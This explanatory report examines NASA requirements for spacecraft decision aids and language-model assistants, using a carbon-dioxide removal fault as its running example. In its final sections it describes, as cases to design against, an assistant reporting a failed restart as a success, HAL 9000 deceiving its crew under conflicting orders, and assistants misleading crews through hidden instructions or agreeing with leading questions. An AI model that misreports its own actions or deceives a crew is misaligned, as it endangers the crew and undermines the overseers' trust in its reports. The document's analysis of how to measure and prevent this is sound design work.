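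The best spoken version is "Warning. Carbon dioxide rising, Module B," but it needs text on the screen to complete it: "W. Carbon dioxide rising, Module B. No airflow through removal unit 2. Cause not yet known. Begin manual restart, procedure 14, by 03:20." The text is correct whether the cause is the valve or the filter, as long as procedure 14 checks both. It uses the same name for the removal unit as the procedure and the label on the casing, and the W identifies the alert level for someone who can't see that the text is red.

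The action appears on the screen because NASA's spoken pattern has no slot for it, and a longer phrase would probably delay the crew's response. This division is sensible for most warnings, but someone sleeping in Module B may need to leave before reading anything. For the few alerts where people have to move at once, a programme should add a third slot so the voice also says "Leave Module B".

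## Explanations, uncertainty and admitting limits

The warning about removal unit 2 did not specify the cause, because either a jammed valve or a blocked filter could have stopped the airflow. The astronaut who responds has 20 minutes to begin a repair and needs help deciding where to start. The manager can now serve as a decision aid, and NASA has three requirements for such aids.

### NASA's three requirements

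V2 10169 requires the system to let the operator decide when to use a decision aid and "which decision aiding strategy to employ". NASA does not define "strategy", but the rationale mentions data, analysis and suggested solutions. One astronaut might want only the airflow readings, while another wants a recommended repair. If a contractor builds an aid that can only recommend repairs, the astronaut has no choice of strategy. A programme should therefore list the strategies it wants the aid to offer.

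V2 10170 requires decision aids to provide "explanations and rationales, and consequences of potential actions", but does not specify which actions. An aid that forecasts only the result of its own recommendation arguably complies, but the astronaut also needs to know what would happen if they chose the main alternative or did nothing. The requirement's rationale suggests that the aid could also simulate a plan the astronaut has chosen and point out its weaknesses.

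V2 10171 requires an aid to notify the operator when a problem is "beyond the aid's capability". NASA wants the notice to come early enough for the crew to supply missing information or look for help elsewhere, such as by calling the ground. Near Mars, that call could take 44 minutes, more than twice the time the astronaut has. The notice should therefore include whatever the aid can still offer, such as a list of the faults it has ruled out.

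### Four kinds of explanation

"Explanation" in V2 10170 can mean several things. Suppose the aid recommends cleaning the filter in removal unit 2.

| Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of what the system did | At 03:02, the manager compared the readings with its list of known faults and ranked a blocked filter first. |
| Cause of the output | The blocked filter moved to the top of the list because the pressure drop across the filter had doubled. |
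| Justification for the advice | A blocked filter would stop the airflow. Cleaning it and restarting the unit takes 40 minutes, and the crew have 55. |
| Forecast of consequences | If the crew start at 03:05 and the filter is the cause, carbon dioxide will begin to fall at 03:45. If nobody acts, it will reach the limit at 04:00. |

An aid can correctly report what led to its diagnosis, justify that diagnosis, or forecast what will happen if the crew does nothing, without doing the other two. For example, if a failed pressure sensor leads the aid to diagnose a blocked filter, it can accurately report that it relied on the sensor's reading, but its justification is wrong because the filter is clean. Its forecast may still be right, since that depends on the size of the cabin and the number of people breathing, whichever part has failed.

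The opposite case is harder to notice. Suppose a neural network makes the diagnosis, and in its training data filters happened to clog at night. It diagnoses a clogged filter because the time is three in the morning. A second program then writes the justification in the table. The justification is true and the advice is good, but the network would have given the same advice if the valve had jammed. The explanation would not reveal this weakness to the crew.

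A contractor could try to meet V2 10170 with a log of what the aid did and one forecast. A stricter version would require the aid to report separately the readings that determined its recommendation, the evidence that supports it, and the expected results of following it, of taking the best alternative, and of waiting.

*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) describes displays designed along these lines for people who run uncrewed probes. The displays show what the onboard software decided, relate each decision to the operators' goals and the spacecraft's condition, and predict what the software may do next. Six people, two of them from the project team, tried mock-ups in an imaginary mission to Neptune's moon Triton. They generally completed their tasks, including working out what had happened after a camera reset disrupted the plan.

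The detailed forecasts used 10,000 simulated outcomes, but participants saw only rough estimates at first. The later version showed a 2 per cent chance of making all three observations the scientists wanted. One scientist remarked that a team could have argued for a month about which to drop before learning this. A crew with 20 minutes has even more reason to see unlikely but important outcomes in the first forecast.

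### Supplying only what the listener lacks

An astronaut in a hurry can't read everything an aid could show. One way to shorten an explanation is to leave out what the astronaut already knows. Researchers in automated planning call this model reconciliation. They attribute a puzzling recommendation to a difference between the machine's model of the situation and the person's. The explanation corrects the person's model just enough for the recommendation to make sense.

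Let C(p, M) be the cost of plan p according to model M, measured for example in minutes. The machine recommends plan r, which costs least in its own model. An explanation E is a set of corrections to the person's model H. It is complete if r is also the cheapest plan in the corrected model:

C(r, H + E) ≤ C(p, H + E) for every plan p

A minimal complete explanation uses the fewest corrections that achieve this.

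For example, suppose the main removal unit has a blocked filter and the spare is idle. An astronaut who has just woken up expects to start the spare, which normally takes 5 minutes, but the manager recommends cleaning the filter, which normally takes 20. Overnight, the spare's valve jammed, so starting it now takes 45 minutes. A colleague also moved the filter tools to another module, which adds 5 minutes to the cleaning, and a fan in Module C slowed down, which affects neither job.

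| What the manager explains | Time to clean, as the astronaut sees it | Time to start the spare, as the astronaut sees it | Apparent best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 min | 5 min | Spare |
| The moved tools | 25 min | 5 min | Spare |
| The jammed valve | 20 min | 45 min | Cleaning |
| All three changes | 25 min | 45 min | Cleaning |

The jammed valve alone is the minimal complete explanation. It justifies the choice, but an astronaut told only this would still look for the tools in the wrong module. The manager should therefore add any facts the astronaut needs to carry out the recommendation.

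*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) examined how people explain plans in a mock search-and-rescue task. In one study, 22 people saw a route through a damaged building and had to mark corrections on a teammate's outdated map to convince the teammate that the route was the best one. Most of the 12 people who could make as many corrections as they liked marked every difference. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of them produced minimal complete explanations, meaning the fewest corrections needed to show that the route was best. Participants were more confident that such corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes.

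In a second study, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best available or merely workable. They earned points for correct answers and incurred a small penalty for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations usually judged the route correctly. However, every route was workable, so participants never had to use an explanation to reject a plan that would fail, as a crew must when an aid is wrong.

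A machine can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what people expect. In the second study, the routes that looked best on the participant's map had an average cost of 16, while the robot's best routes averaged 5.5. Explaining the robot's best routes took 2.5 corrections on average. Even when the route was already the best on their own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

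The researchers knew what was on each participant's map, while the cabin-air manager can only estimate what an astronaut knows. It could use the record of who was asleep and who acknowledged each alert, but someone may acknowledge an alert without reading it. The crew should therefore be able to ask for all the differences when the short explanation doesn't make sense.

### Whether an aid can recognise its own limits

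V2 10171 assumes that the aid can recognise when it can't handle a fault, which it must do before it can notify the crew. The aid may lack this ability, because it can only compare the fault with those its designers listed or those in its training data. The less a fault resembles them, the less reason there is to trust the aid's judgement, including its judgement of its own limits. The notice may therefore be least reliable for unfamiliar faults, when the crew need it most.

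This argument goes too far if it implies that an aid can never detect an unfamiliar fault, because recognizing a fault as unfamiliar is easier than diagnosing it. If carbon dioxide rises while every part of the removal unit appears to work, the aid can report that no known fault fits the readings.

The argument is much stronger for a new fault that looks like a familiar one. Suppose vapour from a coolant leak slowly coats the material that captures carbon dioxide, so the unit loses capacity just as it would with age. The aid diagnoses ageing with high confidence and recommends a routine heating cycle, while the leak continues.

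According to NASA's rationale, an aid might be unable to help because it lacks information or because its design is limited. A strict requirement can cover missing information fairly easily, since designers can list the readings that each diagnosis needs and make the aid notify the crew when one is missing. They can also list known design limits, such as the failure of both removal units at once, but they can't list faults that nobody has thought of.

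Some evidence suggests that AI models do worse when events depart from the procedure. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes more than 600 test tasks based on NASA spacewalks. The models did well at retrieving procedures but significantly worse at planning several steps ahead and handling contingencies. The tasks measured performance, but a model that performs badly could still meet V2 10171 if it warned the crew.

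Engineers have several ways to make such warnings more reliable, each with its own blind spot.

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | The aid notifies the crew when readings fall outside the range its designers tested | A new fault with ordinary readings, such as the coolant leak |
| Calibrated confidence | The aid attaches a probability to each diagnosis, based on how often such diagnoses were right in tests | Faults unlike those in the tests |
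| Abstention | The aid gives no diagnosis when its confidence is below a set level | Wrong diagnoses with high confidence |
| Independent monitor | Separate sensors or software check the aid's conclusions and their results | Errors that the aid and the monitor share, and harm that occurs before the check |

An input check can also cause nuisance alerts. If all four astronauts gather in one small compartment for the first time, the check may flag the readings as new even though nothing is wrong.

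Of these methods, an independent monitor has the best chance of exposing the coolant leak. If the unit is only ageing, the heating cycle should restore some of its capacity. If the capacity does not recover, the monitor can report that the diagnosis is probably wrong, though the heating cycle might do damage before then. A programme can make this check a testable requirement. Each recommendation must include an expected result and a deadline, and the system must notify the crew if the result does not appear in time.

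### Calibration and abstention in numbers

An aid's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the aid is right. Suppose engineers test the cabin-air manager on 200 simulated faults. It reports 90 per cent confidence in 100 of its diagnoses, and 90 of those are correct. It reports 60 per cent confidence in the other 100, and 60 of those are correct. The manager is therefore calibrated on these tests.

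Confidence figures can be calibrated without being useful. The manager was right in 150 of the 200 cases, so it could have reported 75 per cent every time and still have been calibrated. The crew could not then have told from the figures which diagnoses needed checking. A requirement should therefore also specify that the aid assign clearly higher confidence to the diagnoses that are more often right.

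If the manager abstains whenever its confidence is below 80 per cent, the number of wrong diagnoses falls from 50 to 10, but the crew also lose 60 correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long they would take to find the fault themselves and how much harm a wrong repair would do.

Now suppose that in flight, 20 of every 100 faults diagnosed with 90 per cent confidence are new faults that look like familiar ones, and the manager gets all 20 wrong. It still gets 90 per cent of the other 80 right, which is 72. When the display shows 90 per cent, the diagnosis therefore has only a 72 per cent chance of being right. Abstention does not prevent these 20 errors, because the manager's confidence in each diagnosis is above the limit.

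The crew would struggle to notice this from experience. Over five such diagnoses, a calibrated manager would make at least one mistake about 41 per cent of the time. The manager that was right only 72 per cent of the time would make none about 19 per cent of the time. The crew might therefore lose trust in the calibrated manager and keep relying on the less accurate one.

When an aid abstains, it can still help the crew look for the missing evidence, as the SCOPE program does by asking astronauts for measurements. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes a prototype that can also send a robot, for example to take readings in a compartment that could be hazardous or to inspect a connection that the spacecraft's sensors can't observe. The prototype then revises its diagnosis and asks the crew to authorise a response. It keeps observations,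 inferences and actions separate, so an astronaut can see whether the robot observed a blocked filter or the software inferred one. So far, the researchers have shown only that the parts work together, and have not measured whether diagnosis improves.

### Trials of diagnostic assistants

Daphne-AT is a virtual assistant that researchers at Texas A&M University built with NASA funding to help astronauts deal with life-support faults. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes how Daphne receives live data from the habitat and draws most of its answers from a knowledge graph. The graph contains several hundred entries and links that connect equipment with known faults and repair procedures. Users can work with a graphical display or ask questions in ordinary language.

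*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the assistant with 12 people who had backgrounds in science or engineering and an average age of about 25. Working in a virtual model of a NASA habitat, each person tried to resolve five faults with Daphne-AT and five without it. One fault was a failure of the carbon dioxide removal equipment.

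| Average result | With Daphne | Without Daphne |
|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 45.5 | 66.0 |
| Situation awareness score (higher is better) | 5.19 | 4.41 |

The first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for better situation awareness is weaker and comes from participants' own ratings of how well they understood what was happening and what would come next.

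The researchers then took Daphne to HERA, a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews live in isolation for 45 days. Each crew member worked on three faults with Daphne and three without. The crew then worked together on six harder faults, half of them with Daphne. Selva and colleagues reported early on that all results so far showed significant improvements, but in later results, according to Texas A&M Engineering, Daphne made no significant difference to how long HERA crews took to resolve faults.

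Selva attributes part of the difference to the HERA participants, who included engineers and pilots and had more time to practise. If he is right, Daphne may help novices more than trained astronauts, whose skills are closer to those of the HERA crews. Daphne could still have benefits other than speed that this result does not show, such as fewer wrong repairs.

In *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy*, Josan (2024) reported that participants gave Daphne an average trust score of 30.7 in the laboratory and 26.0 when working alone in HERA. The groups had only 12 and 16 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

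The space station trial with a water-quality analyser is closer to real operations, because astronauts used the software in orbit, but its 88 per cent success rate is hard to interpret. Frank reports no comparison with crews working without the software. The astronauts also received equipment diagrams and data displays that they don't normally have, which may have helped as much as the diagnoses. The rate covers only the analyser, because the researchers had no record of the true faults in the laptops that the software also monitored. The rate also doesn't show how often the software was wrong without warning the crew, which a programme would need to know to judge compliance with V2 10171.

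### Whether explanations help people judge advice

NASA wants explanations to help operators calibrate their trust. If explanations do this, people should rely more on an accurate aid than on an inaccurate one. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) assigned 30 people to an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person used it once with explanations and once without. With explanations, participants performed better, had better situation awareness, and reported more confidence and trust. But the assistant's accuracy had no significant effect on trust. This result gives little support to the idea that people trust an assistant less when it is often wrong, though an experiment with only 30 people could have missed a moderate effect.

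In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) compared basic explanations, which described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, with advanced ones, which gave numbers and detailed justifications. People did worse when Daphne's diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced explanations helped especially in those cases. This supports requiring numerical confidence, but the advanced explanations added both numbers and justifications, so either could have produced the benefit.

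Studies outside spaceflight disagree about whether explanations help. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reached the conclusion in its title. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had people answer questions with help from a virtual agent and found that explainability was associated with higher trust and better performance. But *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), an experiment with 28 clinicians working on breast cancer, found that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis.

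A study of skin disease diagnosis, published in August 2026, found that explanations can lead people to follow an AI recommendation even when it is wrong, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. The people who deferred most to the AI were those who did worst without it. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did, and performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

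These findings can be compatible, because an explanation that makes people follow all advice more often will improve results as long as most of the advice is correct. Suppose explanations raise the share of recommendations a crew follows from 70 to 90 per cent, whether the advice is correct or wrong. If 80 of 100 recommendations are correct, the crew follows 16 more correct ones and 4 more wrong ones. If only 30 are correct, it follows 6 more correct ones and 14 more wrong ones. An experiment with a mostly accurate aid could therefore show a benefit even if the explanations did not help people recognise mistakes.

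This makes the coolant leak especially dangerous on a spacecraft. The aid does not detect that the fault is beyond its ability to diagnose, and its explanation makes the crew more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Trials should include faults like this and measure how often people reject wrong advice as well as how often they follow good advice. It would also help if explanations pointed to evidence the crew could check. For example, "Pressure drop across the filter has doubled" is more useful than "The readings match a blocked filter" because it gives an astronaut something specific to check by opening the filter housing.

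MIT reports that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. The AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but people did better on images with atypical features. If the same is true of spacecraft faults, an astronaut's independent view is most valuable when the fault is unusual.

The manager could therefore ask an astronaut to record a diagnosis before showing its own. This is reasonable when a removal unit loses one per cent of its capacity a day, but not when the crew have 20 minutes to begin a repair. Making this step compulsory would also conflict with V2 10169, which lets the operator decide when to use the aid. A programme could make the step the default for slow faults and let the astronaut skip it.

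## Assistants that compose their own sentences, and what they may withhold

An astronaut with 20 minutes to begin a repair may prefer asking a question to reading a page of data. Suppose the astronaut responding to the warning about removal unit 2 turns its valve by hand at 03:05 and asks, "Is removal unit 2 working again?" A manager with prepared messages would pick one of them, but a language-model assistant would compose a new sentence that nobody could have reviewed before flight.

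### How generated answers differ from stored ones

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024) describes such models as conditional probability models. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each piece that could come next, usually a word or part of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

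An assistant that composes its own sentences has far too many possible answers to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text, there are about 10^94 sequences of 20 pieces. Most are nonsense, but no reviewer could read even the sensible ones. Some of NASA's rules depend on having a complete list. V2 10052 requires the crew to be able to understand every electronically stored speech message, and distinguish it from the others, in realistic background noise. Engineers can test that by playing the whole set to listeners. A sentence that an assistant composes and speaks aloud was never stored, so the requirement arguably does not cover it.

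The same question can also get different answers. Designers often have the software choose at random among the likely next pieces of text, and even without that randomness, the answer can depend on the wording of the question and on the earlier conversation. Suppose the assistant is right 98 times in 100 and its errors are independent. If all four astronauts ask about unit 2, the chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer is about 8 per cent, and two people could then start different repairs.

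Predicting text does not involve checking a sensor. Engineers can include the latest readings in the model's input, but the model can still produce "Yes, airflow is back to normal" when the airflow is zero, because that is a likely sentence after someone has opened a valve. Such invented statements are called hallucinations, and they can be as fluent as true ones. A stored message can also be false, for example when a sensor fails, but engineers can trace it to the condition that triggered it.

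### Assistants on stations and in tests

CIMON (Crew Interactive Mobile Companion), a talking assistant, went to the International Space Station in 2018, before astronauts had language models. According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026), it relied on pre-programmed responses and on IBM computers on the ground. A second version followed in 2019 to test flying autonomously and carrying out spoken tasks, and to study whether an assistant could reduce stress. Engineers can review pre-programmed responses in advance. Relying on computers on Earth is a bigger problem, because near Mars each reply would take at least six minutes.

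Pete Bonasso of the Houston company TRACLabs designed CASE, short for "cognitive architecture for space agents", to run a base on another planet. ScienceAlert describes its three layers of software. The lowest controls hardware such as life support and rovers, the middle one executes the software that runs this hardware, and the highest plans daily work and responds to emergencies such as gas leaks. A dialogue manager answers speech. CASE has run a simulated base for only four hours. Bonasso said people need not fear it because "it can't do anything it's not programmed to do". That argument is reasonable for rules that engineers wrote, but it doesn't apply to a language model, because nobody programs its individual sentences.

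The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton has had a language model running on the space station since July 2024. SpaceNews reports that it is intended to answer astronauts' questions using the instruction manuals. The firm called it a payload experiment, according to GovExec's *Generative AI tool is deployed aboard the International Space Station* (2024), and Booz Allen's *Generative AI Is Now in Space* says its primary purpose is to prove that such a model can operate in space. Achieving that shows that the computer and software work in orbit, but not how often the model's answers match the manuals.

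Booz Allen and Meta then built a successor, Space Llama. Space Insider's *Booz Allen, Meta Pack AI-Powered ‘Space Llama’ For Space Station Repairs* says it is meant to replace paper documents and reduce reliance on instructions from the ground. Replacing all the paper could break another NASA rule, V2 10130, which requires an alternative source of information in case the information system fails. NASA's example is paper cue cards for emergency procedures.

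China's Tiangong station received a language model called Wukong AI in July 2025. China Daily (2025) reports that its developers built it on a Chinese open-source model and gave it a knowledge base of aerospace flight standards. The day before a spacewalk that August, two crew members asked it for the work schedule and received links and guidance. One of them, Wang Jie, called the content "highly comprehensive", according to China Daily. The links are more reassuring than the comprehensiveness, because a comprehensive answer can still contain a wrong step and the links let an astronaut check the source.

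Russia sent its GigaChat model to the International Space Station in November 2025. Cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, quoted in Mail.ru's *ИИ впервые в космосе*, says that it keeps records of communication sessions and drafts messages to Earth and other reports, without using servers on the ground. *ИИ уже работает на МКС* (2026) reports that the Russian space agency Roscosmos still called the technology experimental in July 2026. *Use of AI at International Space Station to Be Expanded* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says the agency now plans to bring it into full operation as an offline assistant, but gives no accuracy figures. Mistakes in this job would mostly mislead people on Earth. If the model shortened "unit 2 stopped and restarted six times" to "unit 2 stopped", controllers would look for the wrong fault.

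Two projects on the ground are closer to the cabin-air manager. NASA's Johnson Space Center is working with the software company Red Hat to test a medical assistant that would help crews diagnose and treat symptoms without a link to Earth (Tarre, 2026, *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*). Boeing's engineers had a language model examine a satellite's telemetry and report on the satellite's health in ordinary language (SpaceNews, *Boeing demonstrates large language model for space-grade hardware*). V2 10161 requires this kind of health report, but a satellite has no crew that the report could mislead.

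Maranto went further and let a language model control a simulated probe on a mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus, using the game Kerbal Space Program. The model planned less well as the mission became more complex, although better prompting and carefully choosing its authority over the spacecraft helped. Models have improved since 2024, but the result is still a reason to decide an assistant's authority separately from its ability to talk.

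### What astronauts want

In June and July 2025, Anderson surveyed people who might have to rely on such systems: NASA's astronauts and its analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Of the 123 people she invited, 27 began the survey and 25 finished it. About 63 per cent were analog astronauts, and about 30 per cent had flown in space.

In one of her four scenarios, which closely resembles the cabin-air example, the main carbon dioxide scrubber fails, the backup starts, and AI could help the crew find and repair the fault. The others cover routine checks, life-support management and a hole in the hull. Nobody preferred fully autonomous AI, and the most popular role was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision. In the scenario with the strongest demand for reliability, 92 per cent wanted the AI to be at least 99 per cent free of errors. Up to 84 per cent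 wanted its decisions to be fully explainable.

Anderson calculates a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points. This accounts only for random sampling error, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. The preference for human control is still clear, since no one chose the alternative.

The reliability figure is less strict than it sounds, because an assistant that answers 50 questions a day and is right 99 per cent of the time gives a wrong answer every other day on average. The survey measured what people want from AI, not how it behaves. Anderson says she did not study hallucinations, and recommends measuring how often they occur, whether crews notice them and what harm they do.

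Her respondents disagreed about explanations. One would accept a system that could not explain every decision if it performed better than people. Another wanted the model "frozen" for flight, so that it matched the version on the ground and engineers could run the same scenarios on both. Freezing the model would at least keep test results relevant, since a changed model needs retesting.

### What a requirement can still constrain

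A programme can control where the important parts of each sentence come from, even though it cannot approve every sentence in advance. The table shows five constraints applied to the astronaut's question about removal unit 2.

| Constraint | Acceptable answer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates for critical messages | "W. Carbon dioxide rising, Module B. No airflow through removal unit 2." | No template fits the question |
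| Values copied from telemetry | "Airflow through removal unit 2: 0 litres a minute at 03:05." | The right number appears with a wrong conclusion |
| Cited procedures | "Procedure 14, step 6: after moving the valve, check airflow for two minutes." | The step is real but belongs to a different repair |
| "Unknown" as a permitted answer | "Unknown. No airflow reading since 02:58." (if the sensor has failed) | The assistant answers "unknown" when it has the data |
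| No change of meaning on rewording | "No" to "Is it working?" and "Yes" to "Is it still stopped?" | The assistant is consistently wrong |

Templates work best for alerts because engineers can settle the wording before flight. The assistant must not shorten or replace these alerts. For example, "There is a problem with the air in Module B" fairly summarizes the warning about unit 2, but it leaves out the instruction to begin procedure 14 by 03:20.

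The model can write a sentence with blanks for the number, unit and time, and a separate program can fill them in from telemetry and reject any number the model wrote itself. This stops invented readings, but "Airflow is back to normal at 0 litres a minute" would still pass. Words like "normal", "rising" and "restored" are also claims about the data, so the program would have to supply them too, leaving little of the sentence for the model to write.

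It is safer to have the model only interpret the question. The model would match the astronaut's words to one of a fixed list of queries, such as "airflow through unit 2", and an ordinary program would answer from telemetry. If the screen displayed the query above the answer, the astronaut could see when the model had chosen the wrong one. This method could not answer questions the designers had left off the list. For those, the assistant could offer generated text, clearly marked as unchecked.

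A program can also check that a cited procedure exists and that the quotation matches the current version word for word. The program should display the procedure's title and the equipment it covers, because the instructions for the main unit may contain a nearly identical step.

NASA already accepts "unknown" as the result of a command. V2 10020 requires a visual indication when data are stale or missing, but a spoken answer could omit this warning. A programme should extend the rule to everything the assistant tells the crew. It also has to prevent the assistant from overusing "unknown", since an assistant that always gave that answer would never make a false statement. Engineers can test for both problems by asking the same question with and without the airflow reading. The answer should be "no" with the reading and "unknown" without it. If the assistant answers "no" both times, its answer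 does not depend on the reading.

To test for changes of meaning, engineers can sort each answer into "working", "not working" or "unknown" and check that every version of a question gets the same result. They should include leading questions such as "Unit 2's fine now, isn't it?", because language models tend to give answers that match the asker's view. The test should also reflect how crews speak. According to Mail.ru, developers adapted the station's Russian assistant to loud noise, abbreviations, and a mix of Russian and English.

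### Four ways to mislead a crew

These constraints mainly prevent false statements, such as "Unit 2 is working" when it has stopped. But an assistant can also mislead the crew with a true statement. "Carbon dioxide is within the limit" is accurate at 03:05, but an astronaut who hears only that may go back to bed without knowing that the level will reach the limit by 04:00. The assistant can also omit the failure, for example by answering a request for the day's schedule with a correct list that doesn't mention unit 2. Or it can report the failure too late, for example at 03:25, five minutes after the last safe time to begin the repair.

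Engineers can find false statements by comparing what the assistant says with telemetry, and delays by comparing when it says it with a deadline. To find omissions, they need a list of what the crew must be told. To find misleading statements, they have to ask people what they concluded from the assistant's answer.

A programme might try to cover all of this with one requirement: "The assistant shall not withhold safety information." This clearly covers omissions and probably covers delays. It may not cover false statements, because a contractor could argue that an assistant that gave a wrong answer withheld nothing. "Withhold" also suggests intent, which is hard to verify in a language model and doesn't change the danger to the crew. A better test is whether the right person received the right information in time. The programme must still decide what counts as safety information, and three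 cases show how difficult that is.

### Private medical data

V2 10125 requires a system to protect "sensitive and private data", but it does not mention medical data and leaves each programme to identify what is sensitive. NASA names health as a private subject only in the rationale for V2 10093, which requires a private audio link to the ground. A conversation with an onboard medical assistant is not a call to the ground, so the programme should state that such conversations are private too.

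Suppose an astronaut tells the medical assistant that she has taken a strong sleeping pill. That night, the cabin-air manager is set to wake her if it needs someone to take control. Her medication is private, but it also affects the crew's safety. The assistant can resolve most of the conflict by reporting that she is unavailable without saying why: "Astronaut 2 unavailable for alarms until 07:00." Her three colleagues may guess the reason, but they don't learn what she took.

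Suppose two astronauts who sleep in Module B separately report headaches to the medical assistant. Each report is private and may mean little on its own, but together they could be a sign of high carbon dioxide that the manager has missed, perhaps because a sensor has stuck at 2 mmHg. If the assistant shares neither report, the manager will go on reporting good air. The assistant could instead ask the manager to check the air in Module B with a second sensor, without mentioning names or symptoms.

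Under a rule that always put safety first, astronauts who expect the assistant to pass on their symptoms may stop reporting them. But an exception for all private data would be too broad, since the programme chooses what to classify as sensitive. The exception should cover only the medical details, and the assistant should still report any effect on someone's duties or on the cabin.

### Changes made from the ground

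V2 10126 requires that people on the ground be able to perform all onboard database functions without the crew's involvement. NASA explains in the rationale that the crew is to be aware that such operations will happen, are happening or have happened. The binding sentence omits this, so a system could comply even if controllers changed a file and the crew never found out.

The omission matters more with a language-model assistant, because its answers may draw on those files. Suppose controllers replace procedure 14 at 01:00. At 03:05, the assistant gives an instruction that contradicts what the astronaut learned in training. The astronaut cannot tell whether the procedure has changed or the assistant has made a mistake. The change is therefore safety information, and the assistant should report it with the answer: "Ground revised procedure 14 at 01:00. Step 3 has changed."

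Controllers may send a new version of a procedure to a spacecraft near Mars without knowing that anyone is using the old one. It may arrive 22 minutes later, and the text could then change between two steps of a repair. A programme can prevent this by storing the new version at once but displaying the old one until the crew finish or choose to switch. Controllers would still have the access that V2 10126 requires.

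Notices about ground access must also comply with V2 10125. If a flight surgeon opens an astronaut's medical record, the astronaut should be told, but a notice on the shared screen could reveal to the rest of the crew that something is wrong.

### HAL 9000 and conflicting orders

The best-known spacecraft computer that withholds information is the fictional HAL 9000, which runs a ship bound for Jupiter in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL is supposed to give accurate information, but also has orders to conceal the mission's real purpose from the two astronauts who are awake. HAL reports that part of the antenna system will soon fail, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with it. HAL later kills most of the crew. In the sequel, HAL's behavior is explained as a result of the conflicting orders.

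HAL has orders to be accurate and to keep the purpose of the mission secret, and whether these conflict depends on their wording. Suppose an astronaut asks why they are going to Jupiter. HAL cannot tell the truth without revealing the secret, and a cover story would be false. HAL could obey both orders by saying "I am not permitted to answer that", as long as an accurate answer need not be complete. But if HAL must also conceal that there is a secret, refusing to answer would reveal too much, and HAL could only lie or mislead.

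A requirement that HAL "shall not withhold safety information" would not have prevented it from hiding the mission's purpose, because the people who gave the order could have argued that the purpose had nothing to do with safety. But the astronauts needed to know that HAL had orders to deceive them in order to decide whether to believe its report about the antenna. A programme could therefore let an assistant decline to answer, but require it to say so whenever it does. The crew should also be able to see which subjects are restricted and who restricted them.

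One of Anderson's respondents called HAL's malfunction "quite realistic" and compared it to hidden or conflicting system prompts, which are standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's question. A milder version could occur on a spacecraft. Suppose controllers tell the assistant not to distract the crew with minor faults before a spacewalk, and an astronaut asks whether unit 2, which has a worn fan bearing, has any faults. "No" would be false, and "Unit 2 is operating within limits" would be true but misleading. "Mission control has restricted fault reports until 14:00" would be honest, and the astronaut could ask controllers to lift the restriction.

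*Human-rating Automated and Robotic Systems: How HAL Can Work Safely with Astronauts* (Baroff, Dischinger and Fitts, 2009) proposed adding a standard for automated systems to NASA's human-rating requirements. For a language-model assistant, reviewers would need to examine the standing instructions as well as the software, and re-examine them after every change.

### Whether an assistant reports its own mistakes

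An assistant that can issue commands also has to report what it did. Suppose an astronaut asks it to restart unit 2 and write up the result. The restart fails, but the report reads "Unit 2 restarted successfully." Another of Anderson's respondents expected such behaviour, writing that current AI states falsehoods confidently and, if challenged, will "lie about its lying". The respondent added that a human crewmate who did that would never be allowed to fly. This is one person's judgement and does not show how often it happens.

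A programme that wants to measure how often an assistant reports failures as successes has to choose the right rate. Suppose engineers give an assistant 1,000 tasks and it fails at 50. It admits 40 of those failures and reports the other 10 as successes. Those 10 false reports are 1% of all tasks but 20% of the failures.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Truthful reports, out of all tasks | 990 of 1,000 (99%) |
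| Failures that the assistant admitted | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Reported successes that were really failures | 10 of 960 (about 1%) |

A contractor could accurately advertise 99 per cent truthful reporting even if the assistant concealed one failure in five. If the assistant improved and failed at only 10 of 1,000 tasks, but reported all 10 as successes, its reports would still be 99 per cent truthful. A candour requirement should therefore set the minimum share of failures the assistant must admit.

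To measure that share, engineers need many failures. One way to produce them is to give the assistant a goal it cannot achieve, as Maranto did with a model in one of his three test scenarios. For the cabin-air manager, engineers could jam the valve on a test unit, order a restart and compare the assistant's report with the measured airflow. They could then ask the assistant whether it was sure, to see whether it corrected a false report or defended it.

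Such tests take place on the ground, as Maranto's simulation and Boeing's telemetry trial did. They can show that an assistant misreports its actions, but it may do so more or less often in flight, because a tired crew will ask different questions and equipment will fail in ways the tests did not include.

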